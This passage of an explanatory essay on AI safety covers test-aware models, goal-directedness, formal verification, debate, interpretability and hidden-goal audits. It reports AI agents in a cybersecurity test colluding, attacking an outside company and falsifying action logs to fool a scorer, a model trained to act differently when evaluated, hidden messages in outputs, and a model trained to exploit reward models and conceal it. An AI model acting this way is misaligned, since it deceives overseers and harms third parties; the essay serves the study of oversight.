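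3. There are two possible systems that behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

It follows that these tests cannot distinguish the two systems.

The theorem follows almost directly from the third assumption, since the proof only has to add that identical behaviour produces identical test results. The theorem doesn't show that AI systems of the second kind are common, or that training tends to produce them. The same argument would apply to a bridge that has held every lorry so far, but the second assumption makes the problem worse for AI. If testers choose situations at random from those a system will face in use, its failure rate in the tests is good evidence of its failure rate later. But this no longer holds if the system responds to signs of testing, however many tests it passes.

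Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the first version failed in 0.009 percent of tests and the second in 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.381 percent.

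In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with the label "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was in use. It gave the right label every time on new questions, but in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Two thirds of these answers contained neither label, and all but one of the rest were "refuse". The model had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to the idea of being tested, so testers could have exposed it by rewording their instructions. A more capable model that recognised tests by their content would be harder to catch.

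The paper also contains a more useful result, which limits how far a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let Z be everything the system can observe, R whether it is in a test or in use (each equally likely), and I(Z; R) the amount of information that Z provides about R. Then the probability of any particular action can differ between the two by at most

√(2 × I(Z; R))

If a system can tell tests from real use at most 55 percent of the time, the probability that it takes a given action differs between the two by at most 0.1. If it can do no better than chance, the difference is zero. Developers can therefore make tests more informative by making them more realistic. But a difference of 0.1 would still be alarming if the action were catastrophic, and some situations are hard to imitate, such as having real control over a power grid, which nobody can safely give a system as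 a test.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how strongly an agent pursues a given goal by comparing its choices with those one would expect if it were trying to achieve that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But an agent may also miss a goal because it lacks the ability, so Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what an agent can do and then assess how fully it uses those abilities for the task.

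Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, moved through simple mazes. The model saw the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers made ten mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, ran the model ten times in each maze, and compared every move with the best one. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

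The model sometimes picked up keys it did not need. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model collected that key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key (71.4 percent against 75.5), but with about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

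The model might have had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. Or it might have had only the goal it was given and a mistaken expectation, perhaps from stories and games in its training data, that keys would be useful. Its moves fit either explanation. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that there is no objective fact for such measures to capture. In their view, a measure only indicates how well somebody's formal model fits a system. They first consider a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up there whatever it does, and it is unclear whether this counts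 as success.

Their more serious objection is that the researcher has to choose which descriptions of the goal to test. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description can be made more detailed indefinitely.

Experiments can answer many of these questions. A researcher can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first, and see whether it still runs. Her choice of question doesn't determine what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment will produce a single complete description of the goal. But people checking an AI system may not need one if they can find out, for example, whether it would ever disable its own monitoring.

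### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a cybersecurity test that required them to obtain secret codes by exploiting specified software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, although it was natural to suppose that they were trying to steal the answers.

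The investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote while it worked, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring system, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scoring system for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30 percent.

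These figures alone would not settle the matter, because almost all the agents had both interests. What the agents already knew is stronger evidence. Many were convinced their own task was impossible and had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without solving it. They withheld the codes because they believed the scoring system would check the record of their actions and reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

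This belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they had. An observer who knew this, but had not seen the agents' reasoning, might have concluded that they did not care about their scores. As in Davidson's problem, the observer could infer what the agents wanted only by finding out what they believed.

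METR's conclusion is plausible but not firm. The investigators relied on another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the 100 agents by motive, and did not have time to check its work carefully. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had described them misleadingly. At least 7 percent of the records contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions, though the ones METR found were small and obvious. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so nobody could test the explanation by putting that model in a new situation.

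The agents' written reasoning might also have been misleading. One reason to trust it is that they wrote openly about cheating. They worked hard to disguise the record of their actions, always with the stated aim of fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. This suggests that they were not writing it for a human audience.

Even if METR is right about the attack, "they wanted a high score" does not fully describe the agents' goals. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several of these thought they had little chance of passing anyway, but some wrote that they were acting out of altruism or fairness. They may have wanted to help the other agents, or they may have treated the others' requests as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in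 some circumstances. These explanations predict different behaviour when no score is at stake, but METR did not investigate behaviour in other circumstances.

### What would make a goal identifiable

A goal is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would single it out. Arghal and colleagues list strong assumptions under which experiments on behaviour can in principle identify a goal. The agent must be able to observe its whole situation, always maximise its utility, and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

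Less may be enough if there are only a few plausible goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he behaves as if his is even stronger. She calls, so they will compare cards and the better hand will win. She may want money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. An observer who knows neither her goal nor her beliefs cannot tell from her call which explanation is right.

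An experimenter could tell the two goals apart by secretly showing Alice Bob's cards. If she wants money, she will now call only when her hand is better than his. If she wants Bob to win, she will call only when her hand is worse. This works because the experimenter has fixed Alice's beliefs and assumed that she acts sensibly on them. With a longer list of possible goals, each well-chosen experiment could eliminate half of those remaining, so 20 experiments could in principle find the right one among about a million. But experiments cannot distinguish goals that lead to different actions only in situations nobody can set up.

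The experiment also assumes that Alice doesn't know its purpose. If she wanted to hide her feelings for Bob, she might play for money while the experimenter was watching. Tests of an AI system have the same weakness, so they are much better evidence if the system can't tell them apart from ordinary use.

Information about how a system acquired its goals could help too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants full investigations of AI incidents to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. For instance, if training had often rewarded agents for helping one another, they would be more likely to have learned to value helping for its own sake, or at least to help by habit.

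Finally, an observer might examine how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader can see from the programs which Alice wants money, even if both make the same move. But this is easy only because the variables, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, have names such as "board" and "Bob's behaviour", and the reader trusts that these names are accurate.

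## Third dispute: can proofs and checking procedures replace understanding?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer code, with no version for people to read. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the maintainers of the checking software declared full confidence in it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said no human yet fully understood the proof.

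Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could fully explain why. Some researchers hope to treat AI systems the same way. People who cannot follow a system's thinking would demand a proof that it is safe, and a machine would check the proof. Sceptics answer that a proof establishes only the exact statement proved, and that nobody knows how to write down what people want from an AI system.

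### What a proof checker does

Ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps that an expert could fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof everything is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. One such rule is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". A program can apply this rule by comparing symbols, without any information about what P means.

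Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A large part of Lean translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks the result step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

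Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms. An independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's has had one that affected its soundness. The checkers therefore used several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checking programs also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had proposed something similar,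 that mathematicians rely on a program they had proved correct and have a machine check that proof too.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It does not confirm that this statement is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily the two can come apart. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

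aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that appear to say this. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly formed statement all the same.

People would notice this error when nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

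The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement. The zeta function, ζ, takes a complex number s and returns another. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so people had settled the wording before there was a proof to fit it to. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version.

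Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the ones for the most irregular groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. This is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition let in too much, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than people thought, and the proof would pass.

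Buzzard also examined a large collection of results that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about computer-assisted proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the theorem to calculations on 1,834 configurations, and a computer checked each one (Cook 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*).

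Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his reasoning in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), a proof traditionally convinces people, can be formalised, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through the four-colour calculations in a lifetime, so people have to trust the computer. Their reasons for doing so are empirical, like a scientist's reasons for trusting an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment.

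Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking one. If a good mathematician produces a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the usual sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side, but said this was already true when people calculated by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that experience is part of the evidence for the theorem, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

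The history of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, supports Prawitz. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees said only that they were 99 percent sure of it. Hales then led a project to check the proof by machine, and that project took about 20 work-years.

Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction that clarifies the disagreement. A proof is locally surveyable if one can check each step, and globally surveyable if one can grasp why the steps are enough to establish the theorem. A machine can check the steps, but this does not give anyone the global grasp, which mathematicians still lack for the Riemann hypothesis.

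That loss worries many mathematicians. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target, so if AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark, they may produce true statements faster than anyone can learn from them.

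Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, was already more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. But he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and the medallists did not deny that AI had solved major problems. How useful a bare "yes" is depends on what someone wants it for. A mathematician who hopes to extend the method needs the ideas in the proof, but one who has assumed the Riemann hypothesis in her own theorem needs only to know that it is true. A developer deciding whether to switch on an AI system is more like the second mathematician, as long as the "yes" is to the right question.

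### Checking a difference one cannot see

A kernel has to check the whole proof. In an interactive proof, a strong party (the prover) makes a claim, and a weaker party (the verifier) checks it by asking the prover questions. The verifier may never see an argument for the claim.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If the balls match, she can only guess, so she survives 20 rounds with probability

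(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

The test leaves the man almost certain that his friend can tell the balls apart, even though he cannot perceive the difference himself. It does not confirm that one ball is red and the other green, because she would have done equally well if both were red and one had a scratch that he hadn't noticed.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a mathematical version in the 1980s. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, one can simply show the relabelling. Proving that they are not is harder, since two graphs of 20 points already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings.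 The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new relabelling each time.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can compare the relabelled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has to guess. A false claim has the same probability of passing 20 rounds as in the balls example.

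Both tests work only if the coin toss stays secret. A mirror behind the colour-blind man would let his friend answer correctly even if the balls were identical. Similarly, a safety test loses its value if an AI system can recognise it.

### Conviction without any explanation

Shafi Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. These convince the verifier that a claim is true and give her no other information. A proof qualifies if she could have written a realistic record of the conversation by herself. The colour-blind man could, because he knows when he swapped the balls and can fill in the right answers. The graph protocol qualifies only if the verifier follows the rules. If she sent a graph she had found elsewhere, she might learn which of the two it matched.

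Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also proved, on a standard assumption about encryption, that a claim has a zero-knowledge proof if it has a written proof that a computer can check efficiently. In principle, then, Alpöge could have convinced everyone that he had a valid Lean proof without showing them any of it. People would have known that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they would have had no proof to study to learn why.

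In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of questions are the same. IP (for "interactive proof") is the class of questions on which a powerful prover can convince a verifier who tosses coins and does a moderate amount of calculation. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. "Moderate" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, a prover could convince a much weaker verifier that one player can force a win in a suitably bounded board game, although the verifier could never examine all the lines of play.

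The method turns such a question into a claim about a very long sum, which the verifier checks by asking about random points. For example, let g(x, y) = x + y + xy. Its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, but suppose a lying prover says 6. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover needs values that add up to 6, so it offers 4x + 1.

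The verifier then picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, say 7. The true formula gives 22 and the liar's gives 29, so he must now defend a false claim about g(7, 0) + g(7, 1). After another step like this, the verifier has only one value of g left to check, and she calculates it herself. At each step, the liar avoids being caught only if she picks a number at which his formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101. A sum over 50 such variables has about 10¹⁵ terms, but she would need only 50 steps.

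These results show that a weak mind can check a much stronger one without following its reasoning. However, they apply to questions already put into exact mathematical form, and nobody has yet done that for "Would this plan be good for people?"

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions that a human has to judge. Two AI systems give opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides which was right. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to sustain than to expose.

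Suppose one system gives a false total for 1,048,576 receipts. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They then repeat this with that half. After 20 divisions, the judge only has to check a single receipt. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate could in theory let a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE.

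Real debaters may not be able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many plausible steps that neither side knows which one is wrong, even though the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, divides its argument into steps, and another, the estimator, gives each step a probability without having to locate the flaw. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the estimator considers each 99 percent likely, the conclusion is only about 37 percent likely (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To win, the prover has to pick an estimate that it thinks is wrong and defend that step in the next round. The researchers proved that an honest system can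 win without much more computing power than its opponent, but only if there is a stable argument for the truth, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers how much the judge has to read. For a yes-or-no question that a circuit of s elementary operations could answer, the judge needs to look at no more than about

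log₂ s + 3

bits of the debate. For a million operations, this is about 23 bits. The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who makes no mistakes about those 23 bits.

Experiments with imperfect judges give mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who had no access to a story answered questions about it correctly 88 percent of the time after watching two AI systems debate, compared with 60 percent without help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, many of whom already had strong opinions about COVID-19, to judge claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 percent over advice from a single AI system.

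*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives less encouraging estimates of how often weaker systems could successfully oversee one 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare ability. The estimated rate was 51.7 percent in a debate game, but only 10 percent in a game where the stronger system hid a flaw in computer code. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

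Debate can reduce a difficult question to a simple one, but the judge still has to answer the simple one correctly. If that question is about something she has no concept of, or about a sensor that a thief has fooled, as in the case of the guarded diamond, two honest debaters would have nothing to show her that settled it.

### Running only systems with a safety proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want guarantees that don't depend on a judge's impressions. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose running powerful AI only if it comes with a formal proof that it meets a safety specification written by people. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a small, trusted checker would reject any faulty proof. Computer chips could block code that lacks a valid proof. Because it is hard to prove anything about the numbers in a neural network, Tegmark and Omohundro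 hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

A theorem appears to rule this out. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Jilk applies this to agents in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016). He treats a safety standard as a set of acceptable histories of perceptions and actions, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will always meet the standard.

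If such a procedure existed, we could use it to determine whether any given program P ever finishes. We could build an agent that runs P one step at a time in the background and does only harmless things unless P finishes, in which case it does something forbidden. The agent is safe exactly when P runs for ever, so checking whether it is safe would also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

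But builders can choose which programs to submit and refuse to run any that lack a proof, so they don't have to classify every possible program. Likewise, an engineer designs bridges that she can analyse, so she doesn't need a method for deciding whether any possible steel structure would stand up. Jilk accepts that particular agents can be proved safe, and an agent that never does anything is an easy example. This policy will exclude some programs that are safe but have no proof.

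Jilk's remaining objection to such proofs was the labour of producing a new one whenever the program changed, which would be harder still for an agent that learns. This objection was strong in 2016, but it is weaker now that, as Hales reports, an AI has produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A developer could also avoid some of the work by placing a filter between the agent and the machinery it controls. The filter would replace any unacceptable action with an acceptable one, and developers would not have to verify the filter again each time the agent learned something.

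### From the formal model to the world

Rice's theorem is therefore a smaller obstacle than the gap between the symbols a proof is about and the events people care about. For instance, a filter can block forbidden actions only if somebody has listed which signals to which motors count as forbidden.

Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". Designers could list weapons, poisons and other methods, but the list would never be complete, and an agent with something to gain from a death would look for a method that was not on it. If they instead forbade the agent to cause a death, they would have to define "cause", and they would need an accurate model of physics and human behaviour to predict the effects of an action. A proof about a model that leaves out some effect gives no protection against that effect.

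Some designers try to avoid this by proving things only about the part of a system that makes high-level decisions. Jilk parodies this approach with a system in which one component always outputs the symbol for "good". Proving that this component never chooses "bad" is trivial, but the rest of the system may do anything. In a more realistic design, the component would reason about goals and plans, and a proof could show that it never adopts a plan it classifies as harmful. Jilk objects that such a proof verifies the system's intentions but not their consequences.

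A proof about whether a system intends harm would be a great achievement, but it would use the system's own category of harm. Anyone relying on the proof would first have to know that this category covers what they mean by harm, which is the pointer problem again.

Yudkowsky raised a further difficulty, which he called the "X-and-only-X" problem, in a 2018 discussion of one of Christiano's proposals. It is often easy to verify that something achieves X, but much harder to verify that its maker designed it for X and nothing else. In his example, an AI writes a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run the program and see that it works, but they might not notice that it also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. A formal proof that the program solves all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions of the cube would not rule this out, because radio waves do not appear in the formal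 description of a cube or, usually, of a program.

The program could hide something even in its visible output. If a position had 1,024 equally short solutions, the program could send a ten-bit message by choosing among them, and each solution would still be correct. For this task, the specification can prevent this by requiring whichever of the shortest solutions comes first alphabetically, which leaves the program no choice. A limit on side effects could prevent the radio signals, if somebody has thought of them.

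This remedy works because people can say exactly what output they want from a cube solver. They can't do that when they ask an AI for a research plan or a power station design, because they don't already know the answer. Many outputs will pass any check they can write, and the AI picks one of them. Proofs can still rule out dangers that people know how to describe, such as a program reading files it has no permission to open. Proofs are much less useful for showing that an agent wants X and only X, and tsvibt doubts anyone could know this about a mind that keeps growing.

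### Whether a person and a tool can understand together

Perhaps a mathematician and her proof checker should count as one subject, which understands more than she does alone. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) allows this. It defines how well a subject understands something as how well the subject turns relevant inputs into outputs that satisfy a verifier, and the subject may be a person, a machine or a combination. The paper's example of a combination is Bob and his car. Bob can't explain or recognise safe driving, but he has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him, and the system can't drive without him. In another example, David keeps a physics mnemonic in a notebook, and the subject may be David alone or David with the notebook, depending on the context.

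By this standard, the mathematician and her checker together do not understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis very well. They can reliably tell whether the proof is valid, so they know that the theorem is true. But they don't understand why it is true, because they cannot say which idea the proof mainly depends on or whether that idea would apply to a different function. Neither of them has that information in a usable form.

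Adding Claude to the partnership might supply the missing answers, but the mathematician would have to take its word for many of them. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out came from a machine-written summary and might make no sense. He trusted the Lean code to settle any doubt. Lean can check whether the theorem follows, but not whether an informal explanation describes the proof well.

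A notebook also has no goals, whereas an AI system might. Treating a person and an AI as a single subject assumes that the AI reports honestly and works toward the person's ends. A check on what the AI is trying to do is meant to test that assumption, so the person has to count as a separate verifier.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier's ignorance can lead her to a wrong conclusion. Someone who cannot tell English from French might watch Claude handle French sentences and conclude that it understands English. Her observations are accurate, but they support a different claim from the one she has in mind. The mis-stated version of Fermat's theorem and the scratched ball involve the same kind of mistake.

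People can fix the rules of inference in advance and use them for any subject, so a checking procedure can follow an argument for them, but they still have to understand the claim themselves. Only they can judge whether a formal statement expresses what they mean. AI tools can help with this only by suggesting wordings and finding awkward cases, such as solutions to Fermat's equation that include zero, and a person still has to recognise that the awkward case is a mistake. Developers could therefore rely on a proof about an AI system's goal that no human could follow, but they would have to understand the description of that goal well enough to notice if it left out something they cared about.

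## Fourth dispute: can instruments read a goal out of a network?

As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These have no names to show what they stand for, unlike the variables in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker programs, so researchers have built instruments to try to label them. If these instruments were reliable enough, developers could find out a system's goals without inferring them from behaviour, which always fits several goals. Sceptics doubt that the readings mean what their labels suggest.

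### A direction as a name

At each layer of a language model, the activations for one word or part of a word form a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. One can treat the list as a point in space and the step from one point to another as a direction. To find a direction for a property, researchers collect inputs that have the property and similar inputs that lack it, record the activations, h, for both, and subtract one average from the other:

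v = average of h with the property − average of h without it

They can then replace h with h + αv while the model runs. A positive α should produce more of the property and a negative α less. Researchers call this steering.

Suppose each list had only three numbers. If the lists average (2, 5, 1) when the prompt tells the model that it is being tested, and (2, 1, 1) when it doesn't, then v is (0, 4, 0). We can compute v without knowing how the model represents tests. The direction works like the word "water" in 1750, which referred to whatever the samples had in common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a direction of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In three safety tests that had made the model suspicious, the more of the direction they subtracted,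 the less often the model said it was being tested.

If the samples also differ in other ways, the direction will include those differences. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built an "honesty" direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and used it to steer models with hidden habits. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The direction seems to have captured a readiness to confess, either as well as honesty or instead of it.

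A direction can also reliably indicate something even if the model doesn't use it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found components that responded strongly to particular names, but when he removed fifteen of them at once, the model still ranked the right name higher in 98 percent of the test sentences. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

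### Concepts that people have no word for

Directions can also correspond to concepts that people do not have yet. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched for directions that consistently separated the activations for the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position from those for lines it had evaluated and rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

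Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, without any explanation in words, and finally they tried new positions. All four improved on their first scores, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage contained only a dozen or so positions and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. Still, the result suggests that people can begin to grasp a machine's concept from well-chosen examples. Chess is a favourable case because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the basic concepts of pieces and squares.

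John Hewitt and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model's concepts names that people could use in ordinary sentences. They added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training examples paired requests containing the word with answers that had some property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Afterwards, a person could put the word in a new request and get an answer with that property.

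The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant, and tested its definitions by substituting them for the words in requests. Some definitions worked although they made little sense to a human reader. The word "lack", for example, made the model's answers much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A model's descriptions of itself could therefore mislead a reader, because an English word may not affect the model as its dictionary meaning would suggest.

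### A blind audit

Answer length is much simpler than a goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden goal into a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to test whether other investigators could discover it. The goal was to please reward models, which developers use in training to predict how people will judge an answer.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a study of 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the five errors left out of that training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate behaviors.

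Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The three teams' success doesn't show how much the internal instruments contributed, because a team could find the invented documents by searching the training data.

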